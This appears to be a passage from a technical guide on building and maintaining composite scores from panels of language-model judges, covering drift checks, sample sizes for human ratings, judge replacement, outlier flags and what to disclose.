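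Some evidence also suggests that selection keeps helping as the number of answers grows. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gain from choosing the answer the judge ranked highest rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40. The gain grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that the formula above predicts when errors behave like independent noise. But the results were graded by another language model from the same family as one of the two judges, so any errors it shared with the judges would count as gains.

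A good test uses both the number of answers the real system will choose from and a number several times larger. If the composite score keeps rising while human ratings level off or fall, the larger number mostly leads to selecting answers that the composite scores too high.

### Keep the judges fixed and score the same answers again

Once the composite is in use, the evaluator should pin each judge to an exact version, as Landesberg did with a dated release of GPT-5, because a general name such as "GPT-5" may later point to a different model. The prompt, rubric, temperature and parser also need version numbers, since a change to any of them can shift the scores.

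If the judges score the same 200 answers every month, any change in the scores beyond normal noise must come from the judges or the software. This check needs no new human ratings, but it can't reveal that the judges mishandle a new kind of answer that isn't in the set.

Keeping each judge's scores beside the composite reveals drift that cancels out in the mean. If one judge starts scoring half a point higher and another half a point lower, the mean stays the same, but it will shift as soon as one of them has an outage.

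It also helps to break the results down by answer length and by the family of the model that wrote the answer. A composite that scores long answers 0.5 points too high and short ones 0.5 too low may have no average error but still favour models that write long answers.

### How many human ratings to collect

Fixed answers can't replace fresh human ratings of a random sample of current answers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the differences between composite and human scores, and δ the smallest drift that matters. At a significance level of 5% and with 80% power, the sample size is

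n = [(1.96 + 0.84)·σ/δ]²

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.3, this is 14², or 196 answers. Jain and colleagues' annotators needed 2.4 minutes per item, so this many would take about eight hours.

The formula assumes the evaluator knows the old average difference exactly. If the old average comes from a sample of the same size, its error doubles the variance, so each sample has to be twice as large.

| Drift to detect | Answers, old average known | Answers in each of two samples |
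|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 0.3 | 196 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 142 |

A check with 80% power misses one real drift in five. A weekly check at the 5% level gives two or three false alarms a year, so an alarm is a reason to collect more ratings before changing anything.

Each subgroup needs its own sample. If 20% of answers are long, a random sample of 980 is needed to get 196 long ones. Oversampling long answers requires a smaller total sample, provided that the evaluator weights them back to 20% when calculating the overall average.

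Checking a judge on the fixed answers takes far fewer items because it compares two scores for the same answer. If the differences between repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 22 answers are enough to detect a shift of 0.3 in one judge's scores.

The human raters can drift as well. Including some answers of known quality in every sample helps show whether the raters or the judges have drifted.

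### Replacing a judge

Providers retire old models, so most panels eventually have to replace a judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested how accuracy changes when a newer or larger model replaces the old one. It compared neighbouring versions of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges on four datasets, 18 comparisons in all.

Only two comparisons showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple tests. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, and moving to the larger model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. Consecutive releases among the four MiniMax models differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest improved results on two datasets, but accuracy on PandaLM fell from 77.9% to 76.9%, and exact agreement with human labels on a set of technical questions fell from 59.5% to 53.0%.

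No judge was best on all four datasets, so an evaluator should test a replacement on the composite's own task.

Two judges that are each right 85% of the time can disagree on up to 30% of pairs, so similar accuracy doesn't make them interchangeable. The study's main tests also measured whether verdicts were right or wrong, which doesn't reveal a change in how generous a judge is. Such a change can be large, as with the 133-point difference between two Claude Sonnet versions in Sunkavalli's essay data.

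The safest procedure is to run the old and new judges on the same answers for a while. The evaluator can then measure the average difference between their scores, both overall and separately for long and short answers. After that, the evaluator can adjust or refit the composite, repeat the fault and selection tests, and rescore older systems if they appear in the same ranking. If the provider has already withdrawn the old judge, the evaluator can compare the new judge's scores with the old judge's saved scores for the fixed answers.

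### What outlier flags can and cannot catch

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that shows each judge's score and reasoning, the panel's mean or median, and the spread of the scores. It also flags "rogue judges", whose scores are far from the others.

Suppose five judges score an answer 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2. If the answer deserves a 7, the flag points to a bad judge. But if the answer cites a book that doesn't exist and only the last judge noticed, the flag points to the only sound judge, and deleting its score would make the composite worse. If all five judges miss the fake citation, they all give 7 and there is no flag.

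Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement misses a shared error. Let C be the variance of the error that all N judges share and D the variance of each judge's own error. Then

error variance of the mean = C + D/N

expected disagreement = D·(N − 1)/N

Disagreement doesn't depend on C. With five judges, C = 1 and D = 0.25 give a composite error variance of 1.05 and a disagreement of 0.2. With C = 0 and D = 1.25, the composite error variance is 0.25 and the disagreement is 1.0. The individual judges are equally accurate in both panels, but those in the second panel disagree five times as much, and their composite has less than a quarter of the error variance.

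The common rule of flagging any score more than two standard deviations from the mean also fails on small panels, because an extreme score raises the standard deviation too. Among N scores, none can be more than (N − 1)/√N sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.15 for three judges and 1.79 for five, so the rule can never flag anything on a panel of five or fewer. Flagging scores more than a fixed distance from the median, such as 2 points, works better.

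Lucas and colleagues checked that scores from their language-model measures varied little over five repeated runs. This tests for noise but doesn't show whether the flags identify the right judge.

A flag is best used as a reason for a person to read the answer. The person should also read a random sample of unflagged answers, because a shared bias would not raise a flag.

### What to publish with a composite

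Readers can't judge a composite from its agreement with human labels alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* proposes a minimal audit trail covering parsing, bias tests, correlated errors and statistical tests. Together with the checks above, it suggests the following disclosures:

- the decision that the composite is meant to support, and the failure limit set before testing
- the exact version of every judge, with its prompt, rubric, temperature and dates of use
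- the aggregation rule, including any fitted weights and when they were last fitted
- the number of answers scored, the share that the software couldn't parse, what it recorded for them, and how it handled ties
- each judge's average offset, and its results when answers are swapped or padded
- the correlation between the judges' errors as well as the number of judges
- who wrote the human labels, what instructions they had, and how the evaluator checked them for skew
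- the fault-injection results before and after refitting, and the recovery rate in the selection test
- results by answer length and model family, with confidence intervals
- every change of judge since the first published score, with the results of the overlap

Where privacy allows, the evaluator should also release each judge's scores and raw output. Others can then try a different aggregation rule, remove a judge or correct for length without scoring everything again.
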